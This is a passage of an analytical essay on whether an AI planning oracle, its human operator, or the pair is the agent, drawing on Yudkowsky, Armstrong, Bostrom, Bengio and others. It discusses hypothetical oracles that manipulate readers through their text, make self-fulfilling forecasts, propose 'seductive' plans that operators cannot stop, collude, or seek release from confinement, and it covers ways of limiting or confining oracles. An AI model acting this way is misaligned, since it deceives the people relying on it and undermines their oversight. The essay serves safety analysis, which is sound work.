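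They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Causing it might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be modest because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

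Bengio and colleagues present the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real number could be very different, because a model's mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise slow manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason, and on the same figures the share would then be closer to one in a hundred. Nobody can currently compute *R* or *C* directly. Testers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but tests alone could not confirm it. The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small.

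The guarantee also covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It leaves out misuse, honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, hostile queries, groups of Predictors that interact, and agentic systems that people build on top. Bengio and colleagues must also assume that a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind its guardrail over a long run of answers, such as those given to an operator who asks a new question every morning. They need this assumption because answers that are each acceptable could add up to harm.

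Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the Predictor is an agent with similar guarantees. It would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely.

If Fall had used such a Predictor, it would be hard to call anyone but Fall the agent. He would also have been doing the scaffold's job. Bengio and colleagues require every choice made outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. Programmers can write these criteria into code, but a person at a keyboard rarely writes down why they acted on one answer and not another.

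## The view that the planner is the agent and the person its hands

Fall thought GPT-4's logo was a bad idea but pasted the prompt in anyway. If a planner's choices are carried out unchanged, it may not matter much that a person did the typing. On this view, the agent is whatever searches for the plan and picks it, and the operator is an actuator that can read. Yudkowsky supplied most of the argument in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He was writing mainly about engineering, and wanted to show that a planning oracle, which people ask for whole courses of action, would raise most of the same safety problems as an agent. In later notes he went further and called some oracles agents.

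### Everything above the last line

Karnofsky took comfort in the last line of his sketch, which reports the best action instead of executing it. In the earlier lines, Yudkowsky counted three components whose workings Karnofsky had left unexplained: one to work out what the user wants, one to model the world, and one to find a good plan without trying every possible plan. An agent needs these three too, and a tool also needs a fourth to explain its plan. Yudkowsky thought building either system would take nearly the same skills, just as someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company.

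The planning component also has to do more than go through a fixed list of actions. Even a route planner can't examine every route, so it estimates the remaining distance to decide which ones to pursue, and the route it proposes depends partly on those estimates. Yudkowsky's harder example was the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can calculate exactly what a given sequence of moves will do. By his account, it still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planning oracle that improved on results like these would have to do original research and write its own programs, making many choices before its operator saw anything to approve.

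That supports the claim that the planner does most of the choosing, but it doesn't show that the planner is pursuing anything beyond a good answer. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even answering takes goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he warned that a powerful system without human values would be frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes another early statement by Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence 15*. He wrote that someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" bought the watch, learned as an infant to turn their head, and wanted to answer, even though they don't feel that any goal was involved. An AI, he argued, likewise needs goals to decide how to think.

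Language models have weakened this argument, since GPT-4's developers didn't have to write a goal into it before it could answer questions. But the argument may still apply to systems that have to manage a long investigation. Bostrom thought that a powerful enough search might begin by planning how to search, and that this plan might call for first acquiring more computers or removing anyone likely to interrupt it. If the system acted on that plan itself, the harm would come before the operator had read any plan, and the operator would have no part in carrying it out.

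### Text as a motor channel

Explaining a plan may be less harmless than it sounds. To make an AI "show the user a plan", a programmer has to turn that phrase into something a machine can compute. In Yudkowsky's attempt, roughly, the system models the user and the world, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and picks the explanation that gives the closest match. Such a system chooses words by their effect on a reader, much as a robot chooses arm movements by their effect on a box.

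Yudkowsky's wiki entry on systems that carry out only part of the agent's loop describes a simpler way to get the same result, which is to restrict an ordinary agent to text and treat whatever it writes as a suggestion. Yudkowsky points out that this changes nothing inside the system. For this oracle, "its text output is its motor channel", and its readers are part of the environment it is trying to optimise. The readers interrupt the loop from outside, but the system still produces whichever output it expects to have the best results. Fall would have needed no persuading, but the system might have given a fussier designer the same logo with an invented survey showing that customers loved it.

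In *Tools versus agents* (2012), the researcher Stuart Armstrong considered how people would choose from a list of plans if they asked Karnofsky's tool to prevent human suffering. They would pick "cure all diseases" over "kill everyone", but Armstrong expected the plans to look more like "implement this algorithm, fund that research lab, send this email to this politician". Nobody could tell from such a list where each plan led, so the choice would depend on the tool's summaries.

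The programmers then have to define a good summary, and Armstrong thought this brought back nearly all of the original problem. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan that rewires their minds to agree scores very well. People also can't pick the best summaries from a list, because they don't know what is being summarized. They could train the system on toy problems and spot-check its work, but Armstrong considered this weak protection when a plan might affect the whole future of humanity.

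One commenter replied that Karnofsky probably had in mind a more transparent and less powerful tool. Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky similarly, arguing that Google Maps doesn't represent a city as its users do, yet its designers found a way to display its results that people understand. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to work out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why, but he called this an intuition.

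Another comment on Armstrong's post shows that a system can optimise hard without treating its reader as part of the environment. The commenter proposed an oracle for mathematics that receives some axioms, a statement to prove or disprove, and a description of an idealised computer on which it can run programs. It scores higher the sooner it produces a correct answer, and its operators restore it to its original state after each problem. By most definitions this system is goal-directed, but it has no information about people, so it would have no basis for choosing a proof that manipulates them. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, covers an even narrower system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof. The entry says that people might build it safely, but gives no way to use it "to save the world". It would not have helped Fall either, because an oracle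 that plans a business has to know about customers, and it could hardly learn about them without learning about the kind of person who reads its plans.

### A patient asks for the cheapest cure

A forum user called Viliam_Bur gave an example of how things could go wrong, which Yudkowsky simplified. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The oracle replies that he won't get rid of it, that he will die soon and unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. He despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

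Another user objected that if the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease, the oracle was wrong to tell him that he wouldn't get rid of it. Viliam_Bur replied that the builders might reasonably have asked for answers that were technically correct and cheap, without considering suicide. This is a fair objection to the wording, but the example still works if the oracle says only that the patient will die soon, because reading that forecast leads to his death.

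Yudkowsky used the case to show that changing what the system optimises changes the failure without removing it. Let *a* be the oracle's message, *B*(*a*) what the patient believes after reading it, and *W*(*a*) what then happens. Three plausible ways to score the message are

accuracy = the match between *B*(*a*) and *W*(*a*),

outcome = *U*(*W*(*a*)),

happiness = *H*(*W*(*a*)),

where *U* measures how good the result is and *H* how happy the patient is.

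Some invented numbers show why accuracy can favour the fatal forecast. Suppose that an operation would save 70% of patients like this one, and that the oracle's penalty is the square of the gap between the probability it states and what happens, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. If it honestly says 70% and he has the operation, its expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Suppose a confident forecast of death would lead to the patient's death 999 times in 1,000. By forecasting death with a probability of 99.9%, the oracle cuts its expected penalty to about 0.001. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the oracle scores better with this one because it makes the patient's future easier to predict.

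Scoring the outcome removes that incentive, provided *U* counts the patient's death as bad, but it also removes the reward for honesty. If he would refuse the operation at 70% and accept it at 95%, the oracle scores higher by telling him 95%. Some people would forgive that lie, but it is harder to forgive if *U* omits something he cares about, because the false figure makes him less likely to notice the omission. If the score is his happiness, Yudkowsky thought the system would be under pressure to persuade him to take drugs, though he did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

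All three scores depend on *W*(*a*), which includes the reader's reaction. One commenter replied that a tool would keep the answer separate from its presentation. It would compare the treatments without factoring in how the patient might take the news, then report the result by fixed rules. With the numbers above, it would report 70% whatever the patient was likely to do next. That seems a good answer to the outcome and happiness cases, where the reader's reaction is scored only if a programmer chooses to score it.

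A forecast's accuracy is harder to separate from its effect on the reader. Another commenter thought that self-fulfilling forecasts would need an unusual design that took account of its own output's effects. Someone else pointed out that a forecaster's own behaviour is an ordinary fact about the world. A general predictor would have plenty of data on it and might take it into account by default. It can't forecast the patient's future accurately without accounting for the fact that he is about to read the forecast. Consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues proposed, is meant to keep a Predictor from being rewarded for exploiting such effects. A participant in the earlier discussion mentioned another countermeasure, asking for the forecast that would be accurate if a random event caused it to be discarded. The problem, according to the same participant, is that the oracle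 would predict that people would then put the question to a later copy of it.

### A plan or a message

In *Superintelligence 16*, Grace gave a more general form of the tool side's reply, answering the worry that a system asked for a plan to make paperclips will deceive people into making them. The system could search for words that would lead to many paperclips if it showed them to the operator, or for a plan that would lead to many paperclips if the operator carried it out. Deception helps only in the first search. A system rating plans would rank one that would make a million paperclips above a persuasive one that would make a thousand, even if the first sounded so terrible that nobody would follow it.

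Yudkowsky accepts that such a design is conceivable, and his wiki entry describes a planning oracle that assumes people will obey. So the screen is a limb only for a system that scores its messages by what they cause, and a system can be good at planning without doing that. It is hard to tell which search a trained system performs. One reader of Grace's notes had liked the idea of an AI without goals until Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, persuaded him that people might try to write a program that doesn't pursue a goal, and fail. Ordinary software rarely has that kind of bug, but developers don't write a neural network's behaviour line by line.

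Part of the argument holds even if the system never tries to persuade anyone. Bostrom pointed out that an operator who faithfully follows an oracle's plan can bring about a disastrous reading of the goal, just as if the AI had acted alone. Grace concedes this. Her plan-searching tool has no reason to hide the flaw, but the operator may still miss it. Asking for a preview of the results is of limited help. In *Superintelligence 15* she notes that the system has to summarise a complicated future, and this requires predicting which details might bother the operator. If its model of the operator's values is wrong, it may leave out the detail that matters.

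Armstrong considered a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out, but people would become suspicious after a murder or two and stop. The plan would fail if it relied on people to follow it, so a competent AI planner wouldn't propose it. Armstrong concluded that the AI would propose only plans that its operators couldn't stop or wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. He called such plans "seductive". They might also include asking the AI for more advice, since its supervision would make most plans work better.

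This requires only a realistic forecast of whether people will finish what they start, not any interest in the effects of the tool's own words. Grace's tool avoids the problem by assuming that they will, so it might well print the plan with Abdul in it, and the operator would be horrified and refuse. But it would also recommend diets that nobody keeps to and businesses that their founders would soon abandon, so a user who wants workable advice has a reason to ask for the realistic forecast. One commenter on Armstrong's post saw another advantage, which is that a tool that considers what its operators will accept has no reason to propose killing everyone. That is true of plans whose harm is obvious, but the same filter doesn't separate good plans from bad ones when both look harmless.

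### What the operator adds

If the person were only a pair of hands, requiring their approval would add almost no safety, but Yudkowsky did not go that far. He wrote that he had thought substantially about what is gained, and how much, when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't "made too much progress on saying it precisely". In the comments he added that he didn't mean to deny altogether that a tool might be safer than an agent. Fall could have vetoed the logo at any point, while a robot's arm can't refuse an order that sounds wrong. Yudkowsky did not estimate how much this power to refuse is worth, which leaves a large gap in the argument.

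Bostrom, Armstrong and Anders Sandberg discussed operators as a weak point in a 2012 paper on confining oracles. In his later book, Bostrom worried that a very persuasive system might need only a few exchanges to get its operators to do what it wants. He also noticed that an oracle that tries to be accurate across all the questions it will ever receive has a reason to steer people towards easy ones. He proposed giving it the goal of answering a single question and resetting it before the next.

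An operator who returns each morning and reports the results does almost the opposite. But the risk depends on what the system optimises. If a tool scores only the current plan, later questions don't affect that score, and the reset would mostly throw away useful information.

Bostrom also noted that an oracle and a system that executes commands can substitute for each other. A person can ask an oracle for the easiest way to carry out a command, then follow its instructions step by step. Grace's summary of the book adds that the two are still different approaches to control. People can confine an oracle much more tightly, but they lose that option once they give it direct access to the world.

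Confining an oracle doesn't restrain its operator. Bostrom warned that an oracle could give its operator enormous power, and that it offers little protection if the operator is foolish or corrupt. A system with a fixed mandate might resist an attempt to misuse it, so he thought it was unclear which kind of system would be safest. Suppose a general asks a perfectly honest oracle how to seize a country, and succeeds. The oracle worked out every move, but it would have helped the general's opponents just as readily, so it is hard to describe the general as the oracle's hands.

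## The view that agency belongs to the pair

The general could not have planned the coup without the oracle, which could not have carried it out itself, so perhaps the agent was the two of them together. A participant in the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly suggested that a model and a way of using it might form an agent, even if neither was one separately. The participant compared this to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't.

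Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that work this way. The glasses give instructions for a task, the wearer does the physical work, and the glasses adjust their instructions to what the wearer has done. Chai and Railton also note that an organised group of agents can be capable of agency in its own right.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the head, in *The extended mind*. Their first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. People would call the rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call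 it something else when it happens on a screen. They describe the player and the machine as a coupled system in which both play an active part. Taking the machine away lowers performance, much as removing part of the brain would.

They then make a bolder claim about beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to visit a museum and finds the address in the notebook he always carries. Inga simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did. They point to four features of the case:

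1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed it in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature.

Fall had the first two, at least for a few days. But he did not automatically endorse GPT-4's answers, as the logo showed, and he had not endorsed them in the past, because GPT-4 had only just produced them. So the logo was not Fall's own opinion stored elsewhere. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for hybrid processes like this, which fall between creation that a person directs from within and extended creation. The looser standard from Tetris suits Fall better, because without GPT-4 he would have had no plan to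 carry out.

Even where the argument succeeds, it supports the idea of a larger person rather than a partnership. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is an extended system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's later view that cognition remains "organism centered", then proposes the reverse, in which people extend a machine's cognition. Fall, who wanted to act as the robot's servant, fits this reversed view at least as well as the original. Clark returned to the subject in 2025 in *ChatGPT, extended*, written with Smart and Clowes, and in his own article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. In the latter, he argues that people have always thought with the help of tools and now need to get better at judging when to trust them. On that account, a good pairing requires an operator who sometimes disagrees with the AI.

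### A group of two

According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, research on distributed cognition focuses on how people and tools coordinate their work rather than on one individual. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit went further in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, arguing that some organised groups are agents. For them, an agent has a picture of how things are, aims for how they should be, and the ability to act when the two differ.

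A group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors will open a shop only if demand is high and the rent is low. The first believes both, the second believes only that demand is high, and the third believes only that the rent is low. Two of the three think demand is high and two think the rent is low, but two oppose opening the shop. To hold consistent views, the company needs a procedure that can overrule a majority on one of these points, so its view is more than a tally of the directors' views.

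A person and an oracle would need such a procedure too, along with a shared record and a shared aim. HustleGPT had rough versions of all three. The conversation recorded the cash balance and the goal, and Fall had promised to do everything GPT-4 said, which settled disagreements. But HustleGPT stopped when Fall got busy, whereas a company can usually replace a director and carry on.

### Two tests for an agent

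The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a lower bar, which he called the intentional stance. To take it is to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A pair would pass if people could predict its behaviour more easily this way than by working through its mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. If the two are equally likely at the start, then

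P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible goals, and *D* is the same average over many possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, a fixed rule explained its behaviour far better than a goal did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured a goal by about 940 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, because few rules would have got it there at all. In another run it headed for one balloon and then switched to another. A fixed rule explained this better than any single goal, but the result reversed once the researchers allowed for an occasional change of goal. A test of a pair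 like HustleGPT would need the same allowance, since Fall changed the target on the second day.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might pass for an agent. Their own test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

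0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. A mouse that has learned this will set off to the left in order to slide right. A rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

The test produces some odd results. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition and remarks that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

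One of their examples closely resembles an operator with a predictor. In "actor-critic" learning, a critic forecasts the reward *Q*(*a*) for each possible action *a*, and an actor picks the action with the highest forecast. The critic's own score depends only on accuracy. If *A* is the chosen action and *R* the reward that follows, the critic tries to maximise

−(*R* − *Q*(*A*))².

Described in detail, this system contains two agents. The critic adapts to changes in how the world works, while the actor adapts only to the critic's advice. Neither agent is described as trying to get a high reward, yet the system as a whole is clearly trying to get one. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who treats the actor as a mere mechanism and leaves it out would wrongly conclude that nothing is trying to influence the reward. A coarser description that merges the actor and critic into one agent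 reveals the attempt. This is probably the best technical argument for looking at the pair, because an honest forecaster and an obedient operator can each look harmless when studied separately.

In another example, a robot helps a person and has to infer the person's preferences from their behaviour. The two share one measure of success, and the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this an error, caused by their assumption that separate agents have separate aims. Someone who believes in joint agency might call it the right answer. The method can't show which view is correct, because it doesn't distinguish one joint agent from two that cooperate perfectly.

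### Relaying an engine's moves

Chess makes it easier to see what each part contributes. Suppose a beginner plays in a club tournament with a hidden earpiece, through which a friend reads out the moves of a strong engine. The beginner sends back the opponent's replies and always plays the engine's first choice. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Engine's suggestions | Beginner's part | Result |
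|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmaster takes over and relays just as faithfully | Same | Same | Same moves |
| A weak engine replaces the strong one | Worse | Same | Worse moves |
| The beginner wants to lose but still plays the first choice | Same | Same | Wins anyway |
| The beginner wants to lose and asks for the lowest-ranked move | Still ranked for winning | Picks from the bottom | Loses |
| A programmer reverses the engine's scoring | Ranked for losing | Same | Loses |

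The first two rows favour the view that the planner is the agent, since swapping the person doesn't change the moves but swapping the engine can change all of them. By Orseau and colleagues' method, the very short rule "plays whatever comes through the earpiece" explains the beginner's moves perfectly. A rule that explained the engine's moves would need an enormous list, so "wants to win at chess" is a simpler explanation of them.

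The rows about losing on purpose are harder to reconcile with that view. An engine doesn't adapt to what its user wants unless somebody changes its settings. The beginner does adapt, unless required to relay the engine's moves exactly. So the engine responds to the position, the person responds to a change of purpose, and only the pair responds to both. Losing on purpose is a weak example because a beginner can do it alone. A better one is keeping a game close against a talented child, which takes an engine to judge which moves keep the position level and a person who wants the child to enjoy the game.

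However, neither test determines where to draw the boundary. The engine, the pair, and the pair with its programmers can all pass. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether an analyst finds an agent may depend on which variables they include.

### When a person made the engine better

In centaur chess, people use engines openly and may overrule them. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, helped start it in 1998 with a match in León, Spain, in which both players had a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier in rapid chess without computers. Kasparov explained in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

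A 2005 online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. According to Kasparov, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to look more deeply into particular positions. Either swapping the people or removing the computers would have changed the result.

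The advantage lasted for some years. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament of this kind, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42, though these totals don't show how many of each took part. It is hard to say exactly when human help stopped mattering. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report that its developers argued it improved as they removed human input. Their argument was about training, so it doesn't prove that a person couldn't improve AlphaZero's moves during a game. But engines have since become so strong that a player who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly every game is now a draw.

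The human in a modern centaur team can therefore follow the same procedure as the 2005 winners and contribute almost nothing to the moves. The human has in effect gone back to relaying the engine's choices, though nobody decided on that change. The same could happen to an operator who checks and adjusts a planning oracle's advice, but most work has no score to show when the adjustments have stopped helping.

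### Calculators and culprits

An obvious objection is that, on this view, anyone with a tool forms a joint agent with it. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that, by Clark and Chalmers' argument, a calculator would be part of someone's thinking if they always carried and used it. A carpenter with a hammer also adapts to changes in the world, so the carpenter and hammer together pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

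The swaps in the chess example suggest the reply that a pair is worth calling an agent if replacing either member would change what the pair decides to do. Replacing a calculator doesn't change the sum, and a carpenter with a new hammer builds the same table. But a different chess engine chooses different moves, and a different model might have chosen a different business for Fall. This test excludes a person with a hammer, but it also excludes pairs in which the person faithfully relays the AI's answers. It also makes joint agency a matter of degree.

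A more practical worry is that people will avoid blame by assigning it to the pair. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members, which helps when many people cause a harm but none is sufficiently at fault. A company can pay a fine with its own money, but HustleGPT had only what was in Fall's account, so punishing the pair would have meant punishing Fall.

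List (2021) compares groups with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* because both can be non-human, goal-directed agents. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or somebody had agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, calls the demand for moral AI too onerous. It also argues that agreeing to transfer liability can fill the gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Philosophers have not settled whether a mixed pair could be at fault. David Storrs-Fox gave a talk entitled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" at the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

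### Three senses of "whose agency"

Some of the disagreement comes from using the phrase "where the agency lies" for three questions: who causes the result, whose goal it serves, and who is held responsible for it. In the relayed game, the engine and the beginner cause the win together, since the engine chooses the moves and the beginner plays them, though nearly all of the skill is the engine's. The win serves the beginner's goal. If the organisers find the earpiece, they will disqualify the beginner, not the engine.

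The view that the planner is the agent is most convincing about causes, because the planner does most of the choosing, while the view that the person remains the agent is most convincing about goals and responsibility. Joint agency explains causes better than either view when both members of the pair shape the plan, as in the 2005 tournament, but it is no reason to excuse the person. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could agree about who is responsible for a disaster and still disagree about how an oracle might cause one.

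The answers can also change independently of each other. Uber's software made most of the choices before the 2018 crash, but criminal liability fell on the driver. Goals are harder to trace than liability. If a system misleads the cautious founder into buying the advertisement, she still places the order and owes the money, but she doesn't know that the purchase serves the system's goal instead of hers.

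## Which questions turn answers into action

How much of a decision an operator hands over to an AI depends heavily on the wording of the question. A founder who asks how likely an advertisement is to pay for itself still has to decide whether to buy it. If she asks how to spend the week's budget, she has little left to do except agree. In 2019 a forum post called *Contest* treated the choice of question as a separate safety problem. It offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, ones that would yield useful information without increasing the risk.

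Suppose heavy rain is falling upstream of a river town, and the water will peak in about two days. An engineer has to make one decision an hour for 50 hours, each time choosing from about ten options, such as opening a spillway, piling up sandbags or evacuating a street. She could ask an oracle five kinds of question.

| Kind of query | Example | What the engineer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How high is the river at the bridge? | Everything |
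| Forecast | How likely is the river to top the levee by Thursday? | Everything, though the answer may prompt her to act |
| Conditional forecast | How likely is that if we open the spillway now? | Which options to ask about, and which to take |
| Plan query | What should we do over the next 50 hours to keep the town dry? | The goal, and whether to follow the plan |
| Policy query | Given everything so far, what should we do this hour? | The goal, what to report, and whether to comply |

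### From facts to policies

The table lists the questions by how much choice they hand to the AI, from least to most. A single answer to a policy query covers only one hour, so it commits the engineer to less than a 50-hour plan does. Policy queries still come last because an engineer who asks one every hour and always follows the answer also lets the AI decide how to respond to every surprise.

An answer can be powerful even when the question leaves the AI little choice. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Aaronson invited readers to think of questions for a genie that knows far more than people do but can only point them to evidence they can check. One reader wanted the next 83 sets of winning numbers for large Powerball jackpots, which is only a forecast, and then a strategy for claiming the money anonymously, which is a plan. Another suggested asking for a text of up to 1,000 characters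 that would convince a particular person to do a particular thing. Finding that text takes the same kind of search as making a plan, even though the request looks like a question of fact.

Conditional forecasts need care because the engineer wants to know what an action causes, not just what tends to accompany it. Towns mostly use sandbags when they expect severe flooding, so past records can make sandbags look harmful. Suppose that 32 of the 40 towns that used sandbags in past storms flooded, compared with 6 of the 60 towns that didn't use them. Going by these records, the chance of flooding is 80% with sandbags and 10% without. An engineer who took these figures as advice would decide against sandbags. Statisticians write P(flood | do(sandbags)) for the chance of a flood if somebody simply decides to use sandbags in this storm, regardless of what would normally lead a town to use them.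 Bengio and colleagues apply the same notation to their Predictor's own answers, so that it can forecast what releasing an answer would cause.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well language models forecast events in simulated worlds. It pairs some questions about what would follow from a change to the world with questions about "placebo" changes, which are too small or irrelevant to matter. The engineer could try something similar by asking how repainting the bridge would affect the flood forecast. If the forecast moved much, she would have reason to distrust the other conditional forecasts.

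Some recent systems use instructions to separate conditional forecasts from plans. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a language-model agent in which the predictor's prompt supplies a draft action and tells the model not to "propose, edit, select, authorize, or recommend an action". But the model must also report whether the draft advances the goal, conflicts with it or makes no difference, so anyone who supplies enough drafts can pick one that advances the goal. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) likewise has separate prompts for a policy, which picks an action, and a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next. In one test environment, the next observation can include a notice that the task is complete, so a forecast can reveal that an action would finish the task.

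### Getting a policy from a pure predictor

Suppose that the engineer's oracle gives only probabilities and never recommends anything. She can still get a policy out of it by repeating four steps every hour:

1. Write down the ten options for this hour.
2. For each option *a*, ask for P(town stays dry | do(*a*), *h*), where *h* is the history, a record of every action so far and what followed.
3. Carry out the option with the highest probability.
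4. Add that action and its results to *h*.

With ten options and 50 hours, this takes 500 questions. Fixing every action in advance would mean choosing among 10⁵⁰ sequences, and even the best sequence couldn't adjust to surprises. If each hour could bring just two different reports, a plan covering every case would need instructions for 2⁵⁰ − 1 situations, more than a quadrillion, while the engineer deals only with the 50 that arise.

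The saving is smaller than it looks, because the right probability for this hour depends on what she does in the hours that follow. Say that she could divert water into an old quarry. The town would then have a 95% chance of staying dry if she closed the right one of ten gates an hour later, and a 5% chance if she closed any other. Sandbags would give it a 60% chance whatever she did next. If the predictor assumes that she will pick a gate at random, it rates the quarry at

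0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14,

and she chooses the sandbags. She can avoid this mistake by stating in the question that she will go on asking and go on taking the highest-rated option. A predictor that will be able to identify the right gate should then answer 95%. If it will be no better than chance at finding the gate, the honest answer is still 14%.

To be accurate, the predictor has to anticipate its own later forecasts and what the engineer will do with them. It still has to do much of the search through those 10⁵⁰ sequences, at least approximately, but it outputs only a single number. The engineer never asks for or sees a plan, although the town may end up following a very good one.

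If she writes the ten options herself, the town never takes a step she hadn't thought of. Asking the oracle to write the list too adds only one question an hour, for a total of 550, but removes that protection.

She can also ask what an experienced flood manager with her goal would do now. This is a policy query phrased as a forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same technique with a language model trained only to predict human text. Someone puts a goal into the input, and the model produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

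An operator who receives only the next action can follow it or ignore it, and neither may be a good choice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes experiments that put chess players in this position. Each player gets advice from an oracle that may be trying to make them lose, and this is likely enough that always obeying would be worse than never listening. The paper also considers letting players ask questions. A player could then ask about several moves of their own and check whether the answers are consistent, much as the engineer can compare ten forecasts.

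### What a yes-or-no limit changes

Operators can also restrain an oracle by limiting the length of its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine an oracle that has unlimited intelligence and gets its highest reward for escaping its operators' control. They restrict it to a list of answers that the operators consider safe. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no, and the two think it highly unlikely that either word would lead to its release.

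That protection weakens once the operator can keep asking. A plan of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, is 8,000 ones and zeros long. The engineer can ask whether the first bit is a 1, then whether the second is, and have the whole plan after 8,000 questions. At one question a second, that takes about two hours and 13 minutes. Aaronson also limited his genie's answers to 1,000 characters. He remarked that "hotter" or "colder" hints would be more or less equivalent to such answers because of binary search, in which each hint rules out about half of the remaining possibilities.

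The engineer must make sure that all 8,000 questions refer to the same plan. If several plans are equally good, the answers might mix bits from different ones and produce gibberish. She can prevent this by asking about whichever of the best plans comes first alphabetically.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that combining answers can be dangerous. In their example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. The halves might be dangerous only when joined, and the oracles might collude to make them so. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the arrangement safe only if the operators can verify and reward one half before asking for the other. Nobody could verify the flood plan bit by bit, because bit 4,117 isn't right or wrong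 by itself.

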